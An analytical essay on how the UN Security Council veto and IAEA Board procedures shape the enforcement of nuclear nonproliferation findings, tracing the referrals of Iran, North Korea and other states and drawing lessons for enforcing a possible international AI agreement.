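# The Security Council veto and the enforcement of nonproliferation findings, with its lessons for an AI agreement

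## The Security Council, the veto and the nuclear inspectorate

The United Nations Security Council, a body of fifteen states, has the main responsibility within the UN for international peace and security. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is a separate organisation whose inspectors check that states do not use civilian nuclear programmes to make weapons. When the IAEA finds that a state has broken its obligations to the inspectors, it reports the state to the Council, which can order every UN member to impose sanctions. Any of the Council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto such an order by voting against it.

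Governments drafting an international AI agreement will have to decide what happens when an inspector finds a violation. One option is to refer the violation to the Security Council, and the nuclear nonproliferation system provides several decades of evidence on that approach.

Finding a breach, reporting it and penalising it are separate acts. A finding of noncompliance is a formal decision that a state has broken its obligations. A referral is the decision to tell the Security Council about it (the IAEA's founding Statute uses the word "report"). The IAEA's governing board makes both decisions by majority vote. Any penalty is then up to the Council, which alone can impose binding sanctions. The Council votes under a different rule and has no obligation to act on a referral.

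### From the inspector to the Council

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, divides its parties into nuclear-weapon states and others. The nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, to share peaceful nuclear technology, and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other states promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept IAEA safeguards. According to the Vienna research centre VCDNP (2022), these safeguards are meant to verify that nobody diverts nuclear energy to weapons.

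Each of these states signs its own safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The agreement is "comprehensive" because it covers all of the state's peaceful nuclear activities, and the IAEA judges the state's compliance against it. States have eighteen months to conclude one. North Korea took about six years, according to *UN Security Council's Waning Role in Addressing Nuclear Nonproliferation* (Mutalov, 2025), a graduate student's study of how the Council has handled North Korea and Iran.

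The NPT's five nuclear-weapon states are also the five states that hold the veto. Only the other parties must accept comprehensive safeguards, so the IAEA cannot find a permanent member in breach of a comprehensive agreement. A permanent member that votes no on a nuclear referral may be protecting a partner or its own trade, or acting on its own reading of the facts, but it is not shielding its own laboratories from inspectors. Inspectors under an AI agreement would presumably spend much of their time in American and Chinese facilities, so the nuclear record may make the Council look like a better model for AI than it is.

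The IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors makes the decisions in Vienna. The General Conference of all IAEA members elects 22 of the Board's members by region. The outgoing Board fills the remaining seats with the ten states "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy" and the leading state of any region not represented among those ten. Under Article VI of the IAEA Statute, each Board member has one vote and none has a veto. Decisions need a simple majority of those present and voting, except on the budget, which needs two thirds.

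A vote on Iran in September 2026 shows the difference this makes. The United States, Britain, France and Germany proposed a resolution reporting Iran to the Security Council, and Al-Monitor (2026) reports that it passed by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against it. Russia and China are permanent members of the Security Council, but their votes did not block the resolution.

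Two articles of the Statute provide for the IAEA to bring matters to the Security Council. The main one is Article XII.C. Inspectors report any noncompliance to the Director General, who heads the Agency's staff and passes the report to the Board. If the Board finds that noncompliance has occurred, it calls on the state to remedy it "forthwith", and it "shall report" the matter to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. According to *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, which breaks this procedure into steps, the last three steps can come in sequence or all at once.

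So the Board has a duty to report, but the article sets no deadline, which allowed a long delay in Iran's case. On 12 June 2025 the Board passed a resolution finding Iran in noncompliance. The UK government (2025) told the meeting that the Board was putting off a decision on the "timing and content" of the report. Reporting Iran took a further resolution, which bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) dates to 9 September 2026, almost fifteen months after the finding.

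The other route is Article III.B.4, which requires the Agency to notify the Council if its work raises "questions that are within the competence of the Security Council". This does not depend on a finding of noncompliance, and doubt can be enough. The Board's June 2025 resolution also invoked this article, on the ground that the Director General could not give an assurance that Iran's programme was exclusively peaceful.

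The Agency has penalties of its own, but heavier ones have to come from the Security Council. If a state fails to correct a violation within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off assistance and call for the return of materials and equipment. The General Conference can suspend a persistent violator's membership privileges by a two-thirds vote on the Board's recommendation. These penalties are serious for a state that runs a reactor on fuel supplied through the Agency, but they have little effect on one that makes its own.

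### How the Council votes

Besides its five permanent members the Council has ten elected ones, whom the General Assembly chooses for two-year terms. Article 27 of the United Nations Charter gives every member one vote and sets two rules. A procedural vote, on matters such as the agenda, needs nine votes from any members. A decision on anything else needs nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". The results can look odd to anyone used to ordinary majorities:

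| For | Against | Abstaining | Substantive draft | Procedural motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 (a permanent member) | 0 | Fails | Passes |
| 14 | 1 (an elected member) | 0 | Passes | Passes |
| 9 | 0 | 6 | Passes | Passes |
| 8 | 0 | 7 | Fails | Fails |

The draft in the top row has five more votes than it needs but fails because the one vote against it is a veto. The draft in the third row passes with the minimum number of votes, even though six members decline to support it. The United Nations' *Security Council Renews Sanctions on South Sudan for One Year* (2026) records a real vote like this, nine to none with six abstentions, including China's, which extended an arms embargo, asset freezes and travel bans. The draft in the bottom row fails without a veto because too few members vote for it.

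A permanent member's abstention does not block a resolution, although "concurring votes of the permanent members", read literally, ought to mean that all five must vote yes. Council members were already treating abstentions this way by April 1946, and the International Court of Justice accepted the practice in its *Advisory Opinion of 21 June 1971* on South Africa's presence in Namibia. A permanent member can therefore show its dislike of a measure without stopping it. *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*, an article on Council procedure, gives the extreme example of resolution 2504 of 2020, which passed although four of the five permanent members abstained.

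A Council decision needs nine votes, so the five permanent members need the support of at least four elected members, and any seven elected members who withhold their votes can defeat a draft that all five want. The original Council had eleven members and needed seven votes; an amendment that took effect in 1965 raised the figures to fifteen and nine. While the founders were drafting the Charter, American and Soviet papers proposed a simple majority, but the British objected that the five permanent members would then need only one more vote to carry a decision. Seven was the compromise, as *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement* recounts.

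The United Nations' *Article 27*, a study of the Council's practice up to 1954, lists the kinds of procedural vote that were uncontested: putting an item on the agenda or taking it off the Council's list, ordering the agenda, adjourning, and conducting business. Invitations to outsiders were more contentious. In July 1946 the Council voted on whether Canada could join its discussion of the first report of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission. The Soviet Union voted no and claimed that the matter was substantive. The vote was nine to one with one abstention, and the president declared the proposal carried. The Canadian representative then took his seat.

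A permanent member therefore cannot, by its own vote, keep an IAEA report off the Council's agenda or stop the others from debating it, but it has more power over what comes next. In a joint statement at San Francisco in 1945, the governments sponsoring the UN's founding conference held that the veto applied even to ordering an investigation, because an investigation might begin a "chain of events" that ended in enforcement. They also held that if members disagreed over whether a question was procedural, the veto applied to that decision too. A permanent member could then veto twice, once to have the question classed as substantive and again to defeat it.

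### What a Council decision can do

When the Council agrees, it has powers no other international body has. Under Article 39 of the Charter, it determines whether a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. It may then order measures short of force under Article 41, such as cutting trade, transport links, communications or diplomatic relations. If it considers that such measures have failed or would fail, it may take military action under Article 42. These articles are in Chapter VII of the Charter, and diplomats call the whole set of powers "Chapter VII".

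The test in Article 39 is whether there is a threat to the peace, not whether a state has broken a treaty. The Council may receive a well-documented finding of noncompliance and see no threat in it. It may also act when no treaty has been broken. In July 2006 it demanded that North Korea halt its ballistic missile activities, although, as Mutalov observes, no treaty prohibited the tests.

These powers are valuable to a treaty's enforcers because they extend to states that never joined the treaty. Suppose a state breaks its safeguards agreement and buys its pumps and valves from a neighbour that never joined the NPT. The parties to the NPT cannot give the neighbour orders, but the Council can, because Article 25 of the UN Charter commits all UN members to carry out its decisions. A trade agreement with the offender would not excuse the neighbour, since Article 103 puts obligations under the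 Charter above those under any other international agreement. Article 2(6) also charges the UN with ensuring that non-member states act in accordance with the Charter's principles, so far as peace and security require. The General Assembly, where every UN member sits, can only recommend, as *General Assembly Engagement on Peace and Security in the 80th Session* (Gaston, 2026) explains.

Not everything the Council adopts is binding, though. "Decides" creates an obligation, while "calls upon" and "urges" ordinarily do not. Some states argue that every resolution is a decision and therefore binding, but the United States and others insist on "decides" or its equivalent. In 1993, after North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, the Council "called upon" it to reconsider, which left it legally free to refuse. In October 2006, more than three years after North Korea had announced its departure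 a second time, the Council "decided" that it must still observe the terms of a safeguards agreement. A Council decision can therefore legally bind a state to safeguards after the state claims to have left the treaty that required them, but it does not ensure compliance. North Korea has defied the 2006 decision ever since.

### Why five states have a veto

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on the voting rule at Yalta in February 1945. That spring they and China, the four sponsors of the San Francisco conference, had to defend it before the fifty governments there. Australia led an attempt to narrow the veto and lost by twenty votes to ten. The sponsors' joint statement, which France endorsed, is the fullest account of what the veto was for.

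The sponsors defended the veto partly by comparing the Security Council with the Council of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor. The League's Council could take substantive decisions only by unanimity, so every member had a veto. Compared with that rule, the new one took the veto away from the smaller states and gave the great powers nothing new. The sponsors added that nobody should assume the permanent members would use the veto "wilfully to obstruct" the Council. This was a prediction, because the Charter does not forbid them to use it that way.

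The main argument for the veto concerns who would have to enforce the Council's decisions. Permanent members bore the primary responsibility for peace, and in the sponsors' view they "could not be expected, in the present condition of the world" to accept an obligation to act on a decision they had not supported. Defences of the veto still start from this argument. If nine votes were enough, the Council could order sanctions or military action against the United States, Russia or China. The target would probably ignore the order, which would badly damage the Council's authority, or an attempt to enforce it could lead to war between nuclear powers. On this view, the veto keeps the Council from being turned against a great power, and blocked resolutions are the accepted drawback.

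How well does this cover a veto on behalf of a third state? Not very well, at first sight. Sanctions on Iran or North Korea threaten no permanent member with war. But Council sanctions bind the permanent members along with everyone else. If the Council ordered all states to stop buying a country's oil, China would have to stop buying it, and the sponsors' complaint was precisely about having to act on other people's decisions. Their reasoning does reach these cases, then, though with much less force, since what the vetoing state protects is its trade and influence and not its survival. (Article 27 does require a party to a dispute to abstain, but only on decisions about peaceful settlement, which leaves Chapter VII measures untouched.)

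The five permanent members cannot lose the veto without their consent. Under Article 108, an amendment to the Charter needs two thirds of the General Assembly and ratification by two thirds of UN members, "including all the permanent members". In April 1949 the Assembly recommended that when UN members write agreements giving the Security Council functions, they provide for voting conditions that exclude the unanimity rule (the veto) "to the greatest extent feasible", according to a copy in Papers Past, New Zealand's digital archive. But a drafter cannot simply write the veto out, because Article 27 governs the Council's votes whatever another treaty provides, and Article 103 gives the Charter priority where the two conflict. A drafter can still influence the question on which the Council votes and what happens if it decides nothing.

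## Getting a breach found and reported to the Council

A case reaches the Security Council in five steps: the inspectors' report, the Director General's report to the Board, a draft resolution from some of the Board's members, the Board's vote, and the Director General's letter to New York. No state can veto any of these steps, but the Board still took 454 days to go from finding Iran in noncompliance (12 June 2025) to deciding to report that finding (9 September 2026). The governments pressing the case chose much of that delay.

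### What the Director General reports

The case began when inspectors found particles of processed uranium at places Iran had never declared as nuclear sites. Between June 2020 and November 2024, the Board passed five resolutions calling on Iran to cooperate. During those years, the Agency could either keep asking Iran for an explanation or tell the Board that it had failed to get one. Asking again preserves a working relationship and may still produce an answer, but it also gives a state time to clean up the sites.

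On 31 May 2025 the Director General, Rafael Grossi, sent the Board the report on which it would base its finding, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025). He concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three places, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. All three had been part of an undeclared programme that ran until the early 2000s. Iran then kept leftover material or heavily contaminated equipment at Turquzabad from 2009 until 2018, when it moved some to a place the Agency does not know. Some uranium from metal-making experiments in the 1990s was also missing from the accounts.

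Grossi reported that the Agency could not tell whether the missing nuclear material had been used up, had been mixed with declared stocks or was still outside safeguards. He did not report that Iran had diverted uranium to a weapon, and Iran's safeguards agreement does not require such a finding. Article 19 of the agreement applies when the Agency cannot verify that there has been no diversion, and the Board relied on it in its resolution of 12 June, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025). If the Agency had to prove diversion, a state could protect itself by removing evidence from its sites, and the Board accused Iran of "extensive sanitization".

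### Finding the breach in June 2025

It was then up to the Board's members to propose a resolution. In June 2025, Britain, France, Germany and the United States had reasons to hold back. American and Iranian officials were negotiating, the secret programme was some twenty years old, and Iran could respond to a finding by restricting inspectors further. But five resolutions had brought no credible explanation, and a sixth request would have suggested to Iran that it could keep refusing without consequence. The four governments proposed a resolution anyway. According to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025), the Board adopted it by 19 votes to three, with 11 abstentions. China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against it.

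The same resolution put off the report to the Security Council. One argument for separating the finding of a breach from the report is that the prospect of a referral may push the state to correct the breach. Delay also keeps the dispute out of reach of the veto. The argument against is that each meeting that passes without a report makes the Board's duty to send one look optional.

The Board had made the two decisions separately before. It found Iran in breach on 24 September 2005 and voted to report the breach to the Council on 4 February 2006, 133 days later (IAEA 2005; IAEA 2006). The gap after June 2025 was more than three times as long.

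The Board made its recent finding on 12 June 2025, in a resolution where it "finds" that Iran's failures constitute noncompliance. A resolution that November (IAEA 2025) gives the same date for the finding. The resolution of 10 June 2026, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), only "recalls" the finding and cites the June 2025 resolution. News agencies also date the finding to June 2025, but the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates it to June 2026 and presents it as a result of Iran's refusal to let inspectors into bombed sites. The confusion may come from the resolution of September 2026, which, according to bne IntelliNews, reaffirmed findings from both June 2025 and June 2026.

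The Board made its finding on 12 June 2025, the day before Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities. The finding concerned uranium that Iran had failed to explain for years. The Board later added a complaint about access. Iran has a much better answer to that complaint, because it turned inspectors away after it was attacked.

### Losing access and waiting

A later report by Grossi, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), gives this sequence of events. The Agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and decided at the end of June 2025 to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the Agency. According to IAEA (2025), the suspension would last until Iran's Supreme National Security Council decided that certain conditions had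 been met. Grossi replied that a state cannot suspend a safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

On 9 September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on procedures for inspections at all of Iran's declared facilities. Iran cancelled it ten weeks later, on 20 November, the same day the Board passed a resolution asking for information about Iran's uranium and its bombed sites. Davenport (2025), in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, attributes the cancellation to the resolution. In January 2026 the Agency warned Iran that, without information and access, it would be unable to conclude that no declared material had been diverted. A second war began on 28 February.

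The Board repeatedly put off its report during this period. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the four sponsors' joint statement introducing the September 2026 resolution, lists delays in June, September and November 2025 and in March and June 2026. The sponsors argue that the Board gave Iran more time on each occasion but got no better cooperation.

The sponsors' chronology is right, but it is weak evidence that waiting cannot work. The bombing started a day after the first postponement, so nobody knows how Iran would have used the time. The November episode counts somewhat against the sponsors, since a resolution that did not report Iran to anyone still led to the Agency losing its agreed procedure for returning. Their better argument is that by September 2026 the Agency had little access left to lose. Iran had not let inspectors into any nuclear facility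 in the latest reporting period.

The sponsors also called reporting a "mandatory obligation", and the European Union's diplomatic service, EEAS, described it as a procedural step that the Statute requires. The Statute does require it, but the June 2025 resolution, which the sponsors drafted, left the date open. Drafters of another treaty who want findings reported promptly could set a deadline, or have each finding go to the Council automatically unless the governing body votes to hold it back.

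### The vote of 9 September 2026

Grossi's report of 1 September 2026 described Iran's "continued refusal to engage the Agency". On 7 September he told the Board that the Agency had lost "continuity of knowledge" over Iran's declared enriched uranium more than a year earlier. Continuity of knowledge is the unbroken record that inspectors keep of where material is and how much there is. Once that record breaks, the Agency has to establish again what is there.

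Thirteen other states joined the four sponsors in putting forward the draft. Iran had threatened to retaliate if it passed, as Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, reports. The Board had now voted on Iran four times since June 2025. JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status* supplies the figures for the second vote:

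| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | Finds noncompliance, postpones the report | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| 20 November 2025 | Asks for information on uranium and bombed sites | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| 10 June 2026 | Recalls the finding, leaves the report pending | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 September 2026 | Reports Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

Support grew by four votes, but the Board's membership changed over the period, so this doesn't necessarily mean that any government changed its mind. Burkina Faso cast the third vote against in June 2025, and Niger did so in November 2025 and September 2026.

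Under the IAEA Statute, only the budget needs a two-thirds vote of the Board, unless the Board adds other subjects. FDD's *IAEA Refers Iran’s Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026), a policy brief from a Washington research institute, states that a Board resolution needs the votes of two thirds of the 35 members, which would be 24. That can't be the rule even if the Board has added subjects, because the referral passed with 23 votes. The other three resolutions in the table would also have failed under it. The mistake may come from Article VI.E, which sets the quorum at two thirds of the Board's members.

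A low threshold makes a finding easier to obtain but also easier to dispute. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, pointed out that about a third of the Board had opposed the resolution or withheld support, and rejected its portrayal as an international consensus. One of the Board's 35 members did not vote because it was behind with its payments, according to AP's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council*.

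The Board's remaining choice was whether to ask the Security Council to act or to send it a report for information only, as it did in 2004 with Libya, which had voluntarily given up a secret weapons programme. A request for action gives the Council's members a definite proposal to support, but it risks a public defeat when two permanent members have already voted no in Vienna. A report for information meets the legal duty and leaves room for a settlement, but the state concerned may take it as a sign that it will face no consequences.

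The September resolution was close to the second kind, though it was not labelled that way. In it, the Board asked Grossi to send the UN in New York the new resolution, the two June resolutions and his latest report. As Murphy quotes it, the request includes no call for Council measures. The sponsors told the Board that the text served "one narrow purpose", to fulfil its obligation under the Statute, and did not rule out a diplomatic solution.

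The Council was already receiving Grossi's reports because older resolutions on Iran had come back into force in 2025. The referral added a formal statement by the Board that Iran was in breach. FDD sees this as a political message that Iran still has to meet its safeguards obligations despite the strikes. But Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation, called the referral "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China would probably stop any Western pressure in the Council (interview in Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*).

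### The Council meeting of 27 October

The Council took up the referral 48 days after the Board's vote and 502 days after the original finding. Western states and Bahrain had asked for the meeting, according to the Iranian outlet Kayhan's *نشست شورای امنیت سازمان ملل در پی ارجاع پرونده ایران از آژانس* (2026). Russia and China objected, so the Council first had to vote on its agenda. Anews reports that the agenda passed by 11 votes to two, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. Russia and China cast the two votes against, but vetoes do not apply to procedural votes, so the meeting went ahead.

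Grossi told the Council that he was particularly concerned about Iran's previously declared nuclear material, including 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. He said that inspectors had been available to return for many months, and that Iran had withheld information and access at all facilities, whether or not the attacks had damaged them, except the Bushehr power plant. Inspectors were working at Bushehr as he spoke, and Iran was helping arrange delivery of equipment for checking spent fuel there.

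The 440 kg figure is an estimate from before the attacks of June 2025, and nobody has since verified how much survives. Murphy gives it as 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60%, compared with roughly 90% for weapons. With further enrichment, that would be enough for ten weapons by the Agency's measure. The Agency believes more than 200 kg remains at one site.

Iran's main objection is that it cannot do what the Board demands. Its ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, said that the strikes had made safe access "materially impossible" and that Iran had "neither stopped nor suspended its safeguards obligations". Deputy foreign minister Kazem Gharibabadi accused the United States and its allies of attacking the facilities, disrupting inspections and then using "that very disruption as a pretext" for the resolution. Baghaei denied that Iran had been in noncompliance at all. Vesti.bg's *МААЕ поиска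 незабавен достъп до ядрените съоръжения на Иран* reports that Iran's envoy to the Council, Amir Saeid Iravani, accused members there of double standards for failing to respond to the American and Israeli strikes.

The argument that compliance is impossible is persuasive for a wrecked enrichment hall in a country still at war. It is less persuasive for sites that nobody bombed, and Iran could send some of the missing information without admitting an inspector. Najafi's claim that Iran had suspended nothing also seems to conflict with the law of July 2025. None of this rebuts the original finding, which concerned conduct before the strikes. The charge of double standards is about the Council's treatment of other states, so even if it is fair, it does not make Iran compliant.

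Russia and China have objected on legal as well as political grounds. In a joint statement with Iran on 9 September, they said that the referral "lacks a legal basis" and risked politicising a technical matter. Russia made a more specific argument in the Council on 17 September, the day it and China vetoed the renewal of a panel of experts on Iran. Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* quotes the Russian delegation as saying that the Council had "concluded its consideration of the Iranian nuclear issue". In Russia's view, resolution 2231, which had endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, expired on 18 October 2025, and its expiry removed the subject from the Council's list.

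On 27 October Russia again disputed the legality of the meeting and China attacked American policy on Iran, according to *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. Russia's reading of resolution 2231, whatever its merits, applies poorly to this referral, because the Board was reporting a breach of Iran's safeguards agreement under the Agency's own Statute, and neither the agreement nor the Statute expired with the resolution.

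The parties repeated their positions in Vienna the next month. On 13 November Grossi again reported to the Board and the Council that the Agency could not verify Iran's stocks. Iran had told the Agency that inspections could not resume until the United States lifted its military threat, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). On 18 November Grossi proposed to the Board "gradual, technical steps" to bring inspectors back. Iran, China and Russia answered with a joint statement that made full inspections conditional on an end to the attacks, the removal of all threats and credible assurances that neither would recur. Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’* reproduces part of the statement.

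Neither body appears to have adopted a new decision on the referral in November or early December. Iran's representative addressed the Council in early December about security in the Persian Gulf and the Strait of Hormuz, according to Report.az's *Iran outlines position on Persian Gulf and Strait of Hormuz at UN* (2026).

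## Getting the Council to act on the report

The IAEA's Board has reported states to the Security Council eight times since 1991. Only one of those reports, on Iran in 2006, led to new sanctions within a year. The Council has taken no measure on Syria, which the Board reported in 2011, and it imposed sanctions on North Korea more than three and a half years after the Board's 2003 report. Yet no permanent member vetoed a draft in any of these cases until May 2022. Most of the Council's inaction involved no vote, so the number of vetoes is a poor measure of how much the veto matters.

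| State and date of report | Board's decision | Council's response | Time from report to response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 18 July 1991 | Resolution | Resolution 707, August 1991 | About a month |
| Romania, June 1992 | No resolution; report for information only | None | – |
| North Korea, 1 April 1993 | Resolution | Statement, 8 April; resolution 825, 11 May | 7 days; 40 days |
| North Korea, 12 February 2003 | Resolution | Expression of concern; sanctions on 14 October 2006, after a nuclear test | 3 years 8 months to sanctions |
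| Libya, March 2004 | Resolution; report for information only | Statement, April 2004 | Under two months |
| Iran, 4 February 2006 | 27 for, 3 against, 5 abstaining | Statement, 29 March; demand, 31 July; sanctions, 23 December | 53 days; 177 days; 322 days |
| Syria, 9 June 2011 | 17 for, 6 against, 11 abstaining | None | – |
| Iran, 9 September 2026 | 23 for, 3 against, 8 abstaining | Meeting on 27 October; no measure by early December | 48 days to the meeting |

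Most of the older dates come from *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), which Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, wrote for the UN's disarmament research institute. His claim that every finding of noncompliance passed by an "overwhelming majority" is wrong for Syria, where fewer than half of the Board's 35 members voted in favour. In a study for Harvard's Belfer Center, Trevor Findlay compares the votes on Iraq in 1991, North Korea in 1993, Iran in 2005 and Syria in 2011, and finds that support fell steadily.

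Three of the eight reports did little to test whether the Council would act. Romania's new government had told the IAEA about secret laboratory work under the old regime, and Libya was already dismantling its programme. The Council had already acted on Iraq in April 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, when it ordered the country to give up its weapons of mass destruction and assigned the nuclear inspections to the IAEA. Those inspections produced the evidence for the Board's finding in July.

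The Board does not report every case to the Council. In 2004 and 2005 it discussed unreported nuclear work in South Korea and Egypt but reported neither state. Findlay suggests that the Board may generally be reluctant to hand a case to an unpredictable Council subject to the veto, but these two cases have a simpler explanation. South Korea disclosed its own experiments, which involved milligrams of uranium, and the Agency later settled its questions about Egypt.

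### North Korea, 1993 to 2022

North Korea's case began with a gap of 60 grams between the nuclear material it had declared in 1992 and what inspectors found. According to the Belfer Center study, this was less than the 100 grams that technically counts as a discrepancy, but inspectors suspected there was more. North Korea refused a special inspection. Mutalov recounts that the Board gave it a last chance in February 1993, in a resolution that deliberately avoided the word "non-compliance". North Korea announced in March that it would leave the NPT anyway, and on 1 April the Board found it in breach and reported it to the Council.

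A week later the Council issued a presidential statement, a non-binding text that its president delivers on behalf of all the members. On 11 May it adopted Resolution 825, the non-binding call on North Korea to reconsider, with China abstaining. That year the General Assembly also called on North Korea to comply.

North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the NPT in June 1993, one day before it would have taken effect. The following spring it began unloading fuel from a reactor without letting the IAEA take measurements that would have revealed the reactor's history. The United States then settled the crisis outside the Council. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium reactors under IAEA monitoring in return for a promise of modern power reactors. The arrangement broke down in late 2002, when the United States confronted North Korea with evidence of a secret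 uranium enrichment programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors and, in January 2003, announced that it was leaving the NPT.

The Board reported North Korea again on 12 February. This time the Council's members expressed concern and promised to follow developments, but did not pass even a mild resolution. According to Mutalov, they wanted to leave room for diplomacy. From August 2003, China hosted and chaired talks with North Korea, South Korea, Japan, Russia and the United States. In September 2005 North Korea agreed in principle to give up its nuclear programmes and return to the NPT in exchange for energy aid and better relations, but the agreement did not lead to disarmament.

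North Korea's tests brought the matter back to the Council. After the country launched several ballistic missiles in July 2006, Japan, then an elected member, pressed for a response. In resolution 1695, the Council demanded a halt, but Russia and China insisted on leaving out any reference to Chapter VII. They feared that the United States would cite it to justify enforcing the resolution on its own, by economic or military means. On 9 October, North Korea tested a nuclear device. Five days later, the Council adopted resolution 1718 under Chapter VII, which imposed an arms embargo and a ban on luxury goods and set up a committee to supervise both.

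Over the next eleven years, the Council repeatedly tightened these sanctions, with Russia and China voting in favour. It authorised inspections of suspect ships in 2009 and further restricted financial services in 2013. The heaviest measures came in 2016 and 2017. Coal earned North Korea $1.2 billion in 2016, about 40% of its export revenue, according to Mutalov. The Council capped coal exports that November and banned them in August 2017. In December 2017 it limited deliveries of refined oil to 500,000 barrels a year and told all states to send North Korean workers home within two years. Russia and China voted for this even though nearly 50,000 of the workers were in China and about 30,000 in Russia.

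Russia and China accepted measures that would cost their own employers and traders, but they did not fully carry them out. Mutalov writes that neither seriously tried to repatriate all the workers. He also cites a 2019 report that oil deliveries, mainly from those two countries, had exceeded the limit sevenfold. By 2021 both were proposing to lift some sanctions, such as those on seafood and statues.

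In its resolution of December 2017, the Council promised that it "will take action" to restrict North Korea's oil supply further if the country conducted another nuclear test or launched a missile of intercontinental range. In 2022 North Korea carried out about 90 missile tests, a record for one year, and the United States proposed the promised restrictions. On 26 May thirteen members voted for the draft and Russia and China vetoed it, their first veto on North Korea. The restrictions still required a new Council decision, which any permanent member could block, and the 2017 promise did not oblige any member to vote for it.

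Mutalov attributes the change largely to Russia's war in Ukraine and its need for North Korean weapons, but the dates don't support much of this. Russia and North Korea signed their mutual defence treaty in June 2024, and North Korean troops went to Russia after that, so neither explains a vote in May 2022. Russia's need for weapons also doesn't explain why China vetoed the draft. Both governments had wanted to loosen the sanctions before Russia invaded Ukraine, and their worsening relations with the United States may have made them more willing to reject new ones. The later alliance better explains why Russia went further in 2024 and ended the panel that investigated breaches of the sanctions.

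### Iran, 2006 to 2010

The Council moved faster on Iran. The Agency had been investigating Iran since 2002, but for three years neither its staff nor the Board used the word "noncompliance", which would have sent the case to the Council. Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, wrote of "breaches" and "failures" instead. According to Mutalov, he wanted to avoid a referral. At the time, the United States had just invaded Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist, and Britain, France and Germany were persuading Iran to suspend enrichment.

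The suspension began to break down in August 2005, when Iran resumed converting uranium. In January 2006 Iran announced that it would restart centrifuge research, and the next month the Board reported it to the Security Council. Russia and China were among the 27 members that voted to report Iran, though they opposed doing so in 2026.

The Council started with a statement in March 2006 and a single demand in July. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026), written for the US Congress, identifies resolution 1696 as the first to place binding requirements on Iran's nuclear programme. In it the Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment and threatened sanctions if it refused. Iran called the order unlawful and refused. Five more resolutions followed:

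- Resolution 1737 (December 2006) prohibited supplies of sensitive nuclear and missile technology and froze the assets of people and companies connected with the programme.
- Resolution 1747 (March 2007) prohibited Iran from exporting arms and extended the financial restrictions.
- Resolution 1803 (March 2008) added a few further restrictions.
- Resolution 1835 (September 2008) imposed no new sanctions.
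- Resolution 1929 (June 2010) added an arms embargo, a ban on launches using ballistic missile technology capable of delivering nuclear weapons, cargo inspections and a panel of experts.

Russia and China voted for all six resolutions. The last passed by twelve votes to two, with one abstention. Brazil and Turkey, both elected members, voted against it. The legal basis probably made agreement easier, because it let Russia and China approve sanctions without approving a war. The Council adopted the first resolution under Article 40 of the Charter, which covers provisional measures, and the four sanctions resolutions under Article 41, which excludes armed force.

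Their support still had limits. Mutalov writes that after June 2010 the United States realised that they would not accept UN sanctions on Iran's oil sector, its financial sector generally, or transit trade. The United States turned to its own sanctions, which did not need a Security Council vote.

On 15 July 2006, Russia and China kept Chapter VII out of a Security Council resolution on North Korea. Sixteen days later they accepted it in a resolution on Iran, even though Iran was still a party to the NPT and denied wanting nuclear weapons, while North Korea had announced its departure from the treaty and claimed to have them. The seriousness of the breach therefore cannot explain the difference. China's border with North Korea and its role as host of the six-party talks are more plausible reasons.

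### Syria, 2011 onwards

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. American intelligence identified it as an almost finished reactor for producing plutonium, similar to a North Korean one. Inspectors visited the site once, in June 2008, and found particles of processed uranium. Syria then stopped cooperating. Yukiya Amano, who succeeded ElBaradei, checked the American evidence against other sources, including French satellite radar data. In May 2011 he reported that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared.

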